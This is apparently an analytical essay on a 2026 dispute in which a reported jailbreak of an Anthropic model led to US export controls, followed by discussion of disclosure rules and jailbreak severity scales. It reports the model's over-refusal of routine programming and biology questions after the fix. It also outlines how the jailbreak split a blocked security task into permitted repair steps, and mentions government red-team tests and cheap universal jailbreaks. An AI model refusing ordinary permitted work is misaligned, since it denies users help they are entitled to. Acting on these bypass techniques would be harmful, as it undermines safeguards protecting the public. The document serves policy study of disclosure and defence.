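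Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

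Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the company received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to do so. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

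Under US export controls, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the country. Anthropic would have had to lock out some of its own employees, and it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls against a particular AI model.

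### Two accounts of one weakness

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day, which Nolan (2026) summarizes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. According to Sacks, a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the weakness. Other officials described the ban as a last resort. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company.

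In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed both the danger and the need to withdraw the model. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

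After two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published a fuller comparison. Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write an equivalent demonstration.

If those tests are right, the reported answers provided almost no uplift. But the safeguards were all that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and officials also worried that a gap that let one borderline request through might let worse ones through too. The comparison does not address that concern. It was reasonable to investigate, but nobody has publicly shown that this technique got anything more dangerous out of the model.

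It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company first responded that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Both sources could be describing the same calls, since a company can offer to work on a fix while refusing to take its product down.

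Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist, was the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report in June. Anthropic gave it to her and asked for her opinion, and she says the company is not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several more steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

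Moussouris did not consider this a jailbreak. Programmers who defend software need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thought Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. However, a script that tests a fix usually has to trigger the original flaw, as a Linux reproducer does, so it is also useful to an attacker. A security official can therefore see such a script as help with an attack, even if a programmer considers it routine maintenance.

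Many of her colleagues agreed with her without having seen the report. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so, and that the ban deprived defenders of a good tool while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The signatories included people whose companies do defensive work, so they had a stake in getting the models back, but they were also best placed to know what those models added.

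The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the ban. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials were also unhappy about how many organisations had access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the ban.

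Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. If true, this would be a strong reason to act quickly, but it was unclear what evidence officials had, and the government has published none. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

### The repair and what it cost

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new safety classifier.

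Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same flaws. The fix therefore mostly changes which model does the tasks in Amazon's report. It may still help if it also stops similar but more dangerous requests, but Anthropic has not published a measurement of that.

Much of the burden fell on users who were doing nothing wrong, as the model refused more requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* relays complaints from users that the returned model also refused basic questions about biology. Moussouris later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" and argued that software flaws do not disappear when a model gets worse at finding them.

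The government's legal position was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on powers Congress had never designed for AI systems the public can use online. The ban may also have been vulnerable because US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Older members of the security community remembered a similar fight in the 1990s, when the US restricted exports of strong encryption. A cryptographer printed a few lines of encryption code on T-shirts, with a warning that the shirt was a munition, and encouraged people to wear them across the border (Fortune, 2026).

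### How it may affect people who find techniques

Amazon began by telling the developer and publishing nothing, as coordinated disclosure recommends. But Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the government heard about it, far less than a typical embargo allows. The result was also much more drastic than any known to have followed public claims. Jassy's calls led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a product within about a day, while the government is not known to have acted on the jailbreaks that a forum user and Pliny the Liberator claimed in June.

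This could make researchers who find weaknesses more cautious. They may want a weakness repaired but not want to be responsible for a shutdown, especially of a model they use themselves. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the ban. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked about the company having "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

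Developers have more to lose from disclosure than the people who find the techniques. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the ban could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had written at launch that no model was likely to be completely resistant to jailbreaks. An administration official later held this against the company, telling Axios that it had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. If a company's openness about the limits of its safeguards can be used against it, its lawyers will probably advise it to write less about them.

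On the other hand, the possibility of a ban gives companies a strong reason to respond to people who report problems. xAI, which faced no such pressure, kept Barton-Cooper waiting for months, while Anthropic opened its reporting programme for Fable 5 within three weeks of the ban. Government pressure could therefore push companies to act, somewhat as the threat of publication does in ordinary software, without giving criminals a description of the technique.

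For this to work, companies need to know what will prompt the government to intervene and what will satisfy it. They also need some protection from rivals, who could exaggerate a minor weakness to get a competing product withdrawn. This is much harder to do if the government tests a report before acting on it.

Nobody has published counts of jailbreak reports from before and after June, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can now expect officials to hear of it, because the company has promised to notify them.

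The dispute also made the technique public. Anthropic described it in general terms on the night of the ban to show how harmless it was, and Moussouris gave more detail within days for the same reason. This was fairly safe because Fable 5 was offline at the time. But a finder who confidentially reports a technique to a government cannot count on it staying confidential once people start arguing about it.

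### What the June executive order created

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, working with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Companies would take part voluntarily. The clearing house would coordinate the search for flaws, check that they were real, and help distribute patches.

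The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle in July and said it was already receiving reports. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws people have found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Gold Eagle then passes them to software makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used. People who find flaws in the traditional way should keep reporting them through VINCE.

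Gold Eagle should help with the duplicate reports that Stanley and the other maintainers described in the spring. It deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, and the order does not mention techniques for making an AI model misbehave. The program therefore gives people who discover a jailbreak nowhere to report it. Anthropic has promised to take part, but that will mainly help with the flaws its models find.

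Even for ordinary bugs, companies had some reason to hesitate before joining, because a 2015 law that protects them from liability when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September. The law firm Wiley advised companies to look for other protections, such as contract terms, in case Congress did not renew the law.

A separate part of the order required officials to design, within 60 days, classified tests of new AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would use these tests to decide which models needed special treatment. Developers of those models could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before showing them to other trusted partners. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

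Officials reportedly blamed Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 without waiting for the clearing house, but the order gives little support for that criticism because the clearing house has no role in approving models. The relevant part of the order was the voluntary arrangement for new models, which officials had until August to design.

The export controls did not contradict the order's wording, because they rested on different powers, but they had much the same effect as the licensing it had ruled out. An official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

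*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-August the White House had announced its framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is much harder to justify keeping the procedure secret. Unless the procedure is published, people who discover such techniques cannot tell which discoveries the government would act on, and companies do not know how to avoid a repeat of the events of Friday 12 June.

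### A standing process, proposed but not built

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS wants two government bodies, the testing centre CAISI and the NSA, to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. The two bodies would collect the reports, repeat each attack with variations and try it on other companies' models. They would then rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk. They would also meet AI companies every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

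The response would depend on the rating. The developer might only need to patch a minor jailbreak. For a more serious one, the government could ask for stronger safeguards, restrict the model to users with verified identities, or end public access. Officials could also protect the likely targets, for example by helping power companies secure their networks if a jailbreak made attacks on them easier.

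Amazon's report shows how useful the testing step would be. Anthropic only had to give other models the same code to find that they could match Fable 5. If CAISI had run this test on 11 June, officials would have had an independent answer to the main question in dispute before they called Amodei. They might still have wanted a repair, but the case for an emergency ban would have been much weaker.

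I am less confident about letting these bodies authorise disclosure. The NSA both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a useful weakness secret and unfixed. CNAS also does not explain what would happen if a finder wanted to publish and the government refused. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's independent clearing house, with its fixed embargo and published statistics, would handle that disagreement better, but it would have less power over a company that ignored it.

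CAISI would also need to be much stronger than it was at the end of the year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that by November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director had lasted a few days and the next a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics affect its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

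The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its assessments of Chinese open-weight models had been among the few official sources on what attackers could do without a jailbreak. Attackers could learn nearly everything in those assessments by downloading the models, so the halt deprived the public of useful information while adding almost no security.

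| US arrangement | What it deals with | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Flaws in ordinary software, found with AI | Running since July |
| Framework for evaluating new models | The abilities of the most capable models | Announced by August but not published |
| CAISI, under its new name | Tests of models and their safeguards | No permanent head and no published research, as of November |
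| CNAS's standing process | Reports of jailbreaks | A proposal |

Meanwhile, the industry was working on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, and a draft was open for comment until 21 December. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided what to report, when and how, after their AI systems had broken out of control, and that governments were demanding change.

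### Government bodies that find jailbreaks themselves

Some official testers, like others who find such techniques, have had to decide what to disclose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes the results, which the GAO made public on 18 November. The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a plot involving explosives and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused some requests, and some suspended the investigators' accounts. But the investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained usable information.

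The GAO published these findings without the prompts or the methods. It did not say which chatbot gave which answers, so a criminal could not learn from the report which one to try first. The report was meant to inform Congress, and even without the prompts, a senator who had requested the audit used it to call for legislation.

Withholding so much makes the claim about danger hard to assess. The investigators concluded that the plans were largely viable, but they had also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details had come from. The source matters because a plan that an experienced investigator could have put together with a search engine shows little uplift. Anthropic said the GAO had run too few trials to compare the companies, and the GAO agreed.

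The UK AI Security Institute has published more. In February 2026 it released a paper on a new automated way to find jailbreaks in closed models. CNAS calls the method the strongest of its kind and says it has made jailbreaks easier to discover. The paper gave enough detail for CNAS to summarize the steps for policymakers, but one diagram that CNAS reprints from it has a placeholder instead of the text of an attack.

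The institute's results on individual companies' models have been made public in much less detail. Little became widely known about its GPT-5.5 jailbreak except how long it took and that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Anthropic reported in its documentation for Fable 5 that the institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic also maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked only for some kinds of request, but outsiders have little information with which to judge whether that was the case.

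Carlini divides his own discoveries in much the same way. The division makes sense for an official tester, which depends on companies for access to models before release and would probably lose that access if it published their unfixed weaknesses. Publishing the general method is riskier, though, because it can still work after any one weakness is fixed. Publication is justified only if developers and other testers gain more from the method than attackers do, which is plausible when it exposes a weakness in the best available defences.

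### Rules in the EU and China

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these by their consequences, which include deaths, serious damage to property and the disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates in a test would not normally qualify, because it has not yet harmed anyone. A developer could therefore know about Amazon's discovery, or a much more dangerous technique, without having to report it as an incident.

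The EU's 2025 voluntary code of practice for these developers deals more directly with publication. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 working days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would make a severe risk materially worse. This exception could cover many biological jailbreaks. Still, the code treats publication as the default, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic biology bounties treat secrecy as the default. It is unclear whether participants in those bounties would count as independent evaluators.

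China gives the state a much larger role. Under rules on software and hardware vulnerabilities that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. People who find a flaw generally may not publish it before the company has a fix, and they may not release tools made for exploiting it. Separate rules from 2023 require generative AI providers that discover their model producing illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

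China's 2021 rules were written for conventional security flaws, and it is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as one. If it does, cooperation across borders becomes difficult, because the rules forbid people who find a flaw to share unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Beijing whose jailbreak worked on both DeepSeek and ChatGPT could tell each company about its own model, but could not send the DeepSeek report to a clearing house in the United States.

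## How is the danger of a particular technique rated?

A jailbreak's rating can affect how quickly a developer works on it, which companies and officials hear of it, and how long the finder has to keep quiet. Anthropic has promised to start work at once on the most severe jailbreaks and to tell the government about significant ones, but people can disagree about which jailbreaks are severe or significant. The lack of an agreed way to describe the weakness helped prolong the dispute over Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale.

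Research papers usually report a success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests that the model answered. This rate is a poor measure of danger, because a jailbreak can succeed every time and produce only information already in textbooks. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso complains that many papers measure impact only against collections of blocked prompts. He expects a severity scale to make the real impact easier to understand.

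### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026. Its five levels are CJS-0 (information only), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A scorer gives the jailbreak points on four axes and adds them up to find the level.

Anthropic uses the term "capability gain" for uplift, or how far one successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if only some of the answers work and picking them out takes an expert, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

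Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which a technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0. Breadth matters partly because many attacks take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with every step.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and language-model skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Hacking expertise is left out because the first axis already covers it. The scorer assumes the attacker already knows the technique.

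Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

Two rules modify the total. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, and the scorer may raise the final level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

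- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as details of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak is much worse in combination with other unfixed weaknesses.

A jailbreak that gives attackers twice as much help on twice as many tasks is roughly four times as dangerous, so the factors multiply. Adding points can still work if each extra point stands for a multiplication of the danger, as on a logarithmic scale, and Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit. The scale also needs a special rule for zero gain, because a useless jailbreak has no danger to multiply but would otherwise collect points for being public and easy to use. It is less clear why a point for breadth should represent the same increase in danger as a point for discoverability.

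Anthropic illustrated the scale with several examples, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes those at the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to produce an SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### The same answer in 2021 and today

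Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component built into a huge number of programs, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding this flaw at different times. In December 2021, the jailbreak would be severe, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets the model to do the same thing adds no capability and is rated CJS-0.

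Ratings therefore go out of date, and a developer with a long list of unfixed jailbreaks should rescore them from time to time. The rule against lowering a level presumably applies only within a single assessment, since otherwise no rating could fall as other tools caught up.

The example is easier to score now than it would have been in 2021. Someone rating the jailbreak then would have had to establish that no other tool could find the flaw. They could have tried the obvious scanners and models, but not a private tool that some criminal group might have built.

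### Two other schemes

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari says it is meant to give developers a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards and to see which weaknesses need attention. The framework is open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

It also has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together give a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain limits the other scores in both directions, so a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new cannot get a high rating just because it is popular. A zero means that the developer's ordinary policies and security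 procedures are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that the developer should ignore it.

The definitions are a little more concrete than Anthropic's. A jailbreak scores 3 for scope if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding software flaws and writing malware. It scores 3 for deployment if a beginner can use it with little effort to carry out an automated attack, and 0 if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout.

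CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft. They have no points and are meant for government officials.

| What the scorer considers | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much work it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
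| How easily attackers can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| How long the model keeps cooperating | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

The CNAS scale differs from the other two mainly in rating depth, or how long a jailbreak keeps working. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single reply, those that last through a conversation, and those that hold while a model works on a long task by itself. A single reply might contain a few lines of attack code, whereas a model that keeps cooperating for hours could search a network and adapt to what it finds. The other two scales partly account for depth, because a jailbreak that fails after one reply requires more human effort. But depth also changes what the attacker can achieve, so it seems worth recording separately.

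The CNAS scheme covers every kind of dangerous request, while the other two cover only cyberattacks. The CNAS scheme also distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt. Anthropic gives any technique that is already public the highest score for discoverability, although a reader with only a general description may still need weeks of work to use it.

### One technique, scored before and after publication

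Suppose a team uses a large budget and many servers to find a jailbreak for a well-defended closed model. The jailbreak gives an attacker nearly all the capabilities the model would have without safeguards, far more than any freely available model offers. It works for finding flaws and for writing malware. Using it takes some skill, so it scores 1 for ease of deployment. The table applies the Forum's four scores and assumes each part of the rating is a simple sum.

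| | Confidential | Method published | Automatic tool published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Severity (out of 6)** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Likelihood (out of 6)** | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total (out of 12)** | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Publication raises the rating even though neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed. Publishing the method adds three points because attackers no longer have to pay for the search. Publishing a program that automates it adds two more because beginners can then use it. On Anthropic's scale, publication would raise discoverability from 0 to the maximum, and the jailbreak would move up a level if its total was already close enough to the next level.

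A finder deciding whether to publish should score the technique as if it were already public. A confidential jailbreak may score low only because nobody else knows about it, and publication would change that. If the capability gain is zero, publication does not change the rating on either scale. A complete fix also brings the gain to zero if the technique works on no other model, and the finder can then publish with much less risk.

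Rating a technique as less dangerous while it is secret can also give its finder a reason to publish it. A developer that handles the highest ratings first will deal with a public jailbreak before a confidential report, which makes sense because attackers can already use the public one. But the finder who reported confidentially may wait months, and can see that publishing would get the report handled sooner. The developer could avoid this by giving each report two ratings, one for its present danger and one for its danger if it leaked, and basing the report's deadline on the second rating.

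### The trouble with a zero

The score for capability gain matters most, because a zero ends the assessment. This rule favours Anthropic's argument in the dispute over Fable 5 that other models could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's demonstration would probably be rated CJS-0.

But officials also feared that the same gap might let through something worse. Anthropic's scale considers the range of tasks under breadth, which a scorer never reaches after giving a zero for capability gain. Someone who discovers a technique may also have good reasons to demonstrate it on easy, well-known flaws, for example to avoid creating a new weapon. Before giving a zero, a scorer should try the technique on the hardest tasks the safeguards are meant to block.

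As worded, the first axis also gives a higher rating to jailbreaks that help experts than to those that help only beginners. This makes sense if the main danger is a new kind of attack that only an expert could carry out. But a jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into competent extortionists might do more total damage than one that saved a few experts a week of work. Mitchell's summary leaves some room for such cases, because a technique can count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

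### What counts as already available

A score of zero also depends on what the scorer compares the jailbroken model with. For this comparison, Anthropic lists scanners, public attack tools and comparable publicly available AI systems. It makes a similar comparison when deciding what Fable 5 should refuse, and aims to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find.

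The comparison can change within months. In July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 could not take control of the Chrome browser in testing, so a jailbreak that unlocked this ability in a leading closed model would have scored highly. Later that year, Anthropic tested a newer open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on building attacks against Chrome. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's abilities would have given an attacker little extra help with that task.

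Anthropic benefits in two ways from evidence that a free Chinese rival is dangerous. Anthropic sells closed models and has called for more regulation, so the evidence supports its case. The evidence also lowers the danger rating of any jailbreak for Anthropic's own models. These interests are a good reason for someone else to choose the baseline, though they don't make the test results wrong.

Some attackers also lack the means to run a free model. Tom's Hardware notes that running GLM-5.3 at a workable level with its refusals removed would take an enormous amount of computing power. A government could afford that but a teenager could not, so the same jailbreak might be worthless to the government and valuable to the teenager. A rating should therefore state which attackers the scorer had in mind.

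Published jailbreaks can become part of the baseline too. Grok 4.5 had 448 known universal jailbreaks after FAR.AI's tests. Any further jailbreak that unlocked the same abilities would presumably score zero for capability gain. Each score would be correct, but together they would hide how easy the model was to jailbreak, so a model's overall resistance to attack needs to be measured separately.

### Would two scorers agree?

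There appears to be no published test of whether independent scorers reach the same rating on either scale. Such a test would be simple to run. Several teams could rate the same twenty reports without consulting each other, then check how often their levels differed and which axis caused the differences.

Anthropic's wording allows two scorers to rate the same technique very differently. Suppose a technique is as simple as rewriting a request in verse, and its finder reports it confidentially. One scorer could give it full marks for discoverability because anyone might think of it, while another could give it 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping it secret.

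Ease of weaponization has a similar problem, because two descriptions of it can lead to different scores. According to an outline of the scale reproduced in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic gives low scores to jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries. El lado del mal describes the same axis as whether someone can automate the technique and build it into a tool. A jailbreak that fails 49 times out of 50 would score low under the first description but could score high under the second, because a program can keep retrying without help.

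Measurements could replace some of these judgements. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which was $24 for one that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks. A scale could, for example, give a technique full marks for discoverability if it costs less than $100 to find, and none if it costs more than $10,000. Such estimates are rough, but two scorers using the same figures would give the same score.

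Agreement is also harder when the scorers have something to gain. Developers currently grade the reports about their own models, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave have complained. The rule against lowering a calculated rating does not stop a developer from giving too few points in the first place, and a zero for capability gain is enough to determine the rating.

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the scale as part of Anthropic's attempt to write rules for the whole industry. Handing the work to the Frontier Model Forum only partly addresses that concern, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum. The newsletter Resilient Cyber favors an independent body such as OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on software security and already has a draft system for scoring many kinds of AI weakness. The newsletter's author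 is a founding member of that scoring project, but the argument for independence is still good. Software companies would not be trusted with the final say on how serious their own flaws are, and AI companies have the same conflict of interest.

### What software scores got wrong

Both new scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams needed it because they had more flaws than they could fix. AI developers are in a similar position. In June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If developers cannot prevent all jailbreaks, they have to decide which ones to deal with first.

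CVSS gave companies and officials a common way to describe how severe a flaw is, but it worked badly for deciding which flaws to fix first. The newsletter cites research which found that fixing flaws according to their CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. Attackers may never use a severe flaw but exploit a less severe one every day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that also considers whether attackers are already using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet.

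Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation using EPSS can get the same protection as with a CVSS-based strategy, with about an eighth of the repair work. There is no equivalent system for jailbreaks. The scores for discovery and deployment indicate whether attackers could use a technique, but not whether they do. Developers could estimate actual use from the accounts they ban, and a sudden increase in attempts would be a better reason to act quickly than a high score.

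CVSS scores also leave out where the flawed software is running. The newsletter criticises Anthropic's scale for the same omission, because a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers. Each customer would have to adjust the rating for how it uses the model, and the newsletter predicts that most will not bother, as happened with CVSS. This adjustment matters most when someone attacks another organisation's model. A criminal who jailbreaks a model from his own account can connect it to whatever tools he likes, so how other customers use the model makes no difference.

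### Why biology and chemistry are separate

Anthropic pays for universal biological jailbreaks but grades them with an internal marking scheme rather than the CJS scale. One likely reason is that capability gain is much easier to test in cyberattacks than in biology. A scorer can run the attack code on a spare computer and give the same task to a free model, perhaps getting an answer within hours. Checking whether a biological answer would help someone could require laboratory work that grading a report would not justify.

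If a jailbreak has even a small chance of helping someone cause a pandemic, a scorer can't safely round its capability gain down to zero just because most of the answer is in textbooks. The part that isn't in textbooks might be a single practical detail that the scorer doesn't recognise as important.

Such jailbreaks can be scored without measuring uplift. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a scoring system from the AI security project 0DIN that covers chemical and biological threats as well as illicit drugs. The system rates how much prohibited content a model produces on a scale from 0 to 100, then combines these ratings into a score from 0 to 10. This makes reports easier to compare, but a model could score highly without helping anyone, for example by reciting a chapter from a library book.

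The axes other than capability gain would be easier to extend to biology. A scorer can judge without a laboratory how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how much skill it takes to use, and whether it is already on social media. A developer could publish those scores and have outside biologists assess the capability gain in private.
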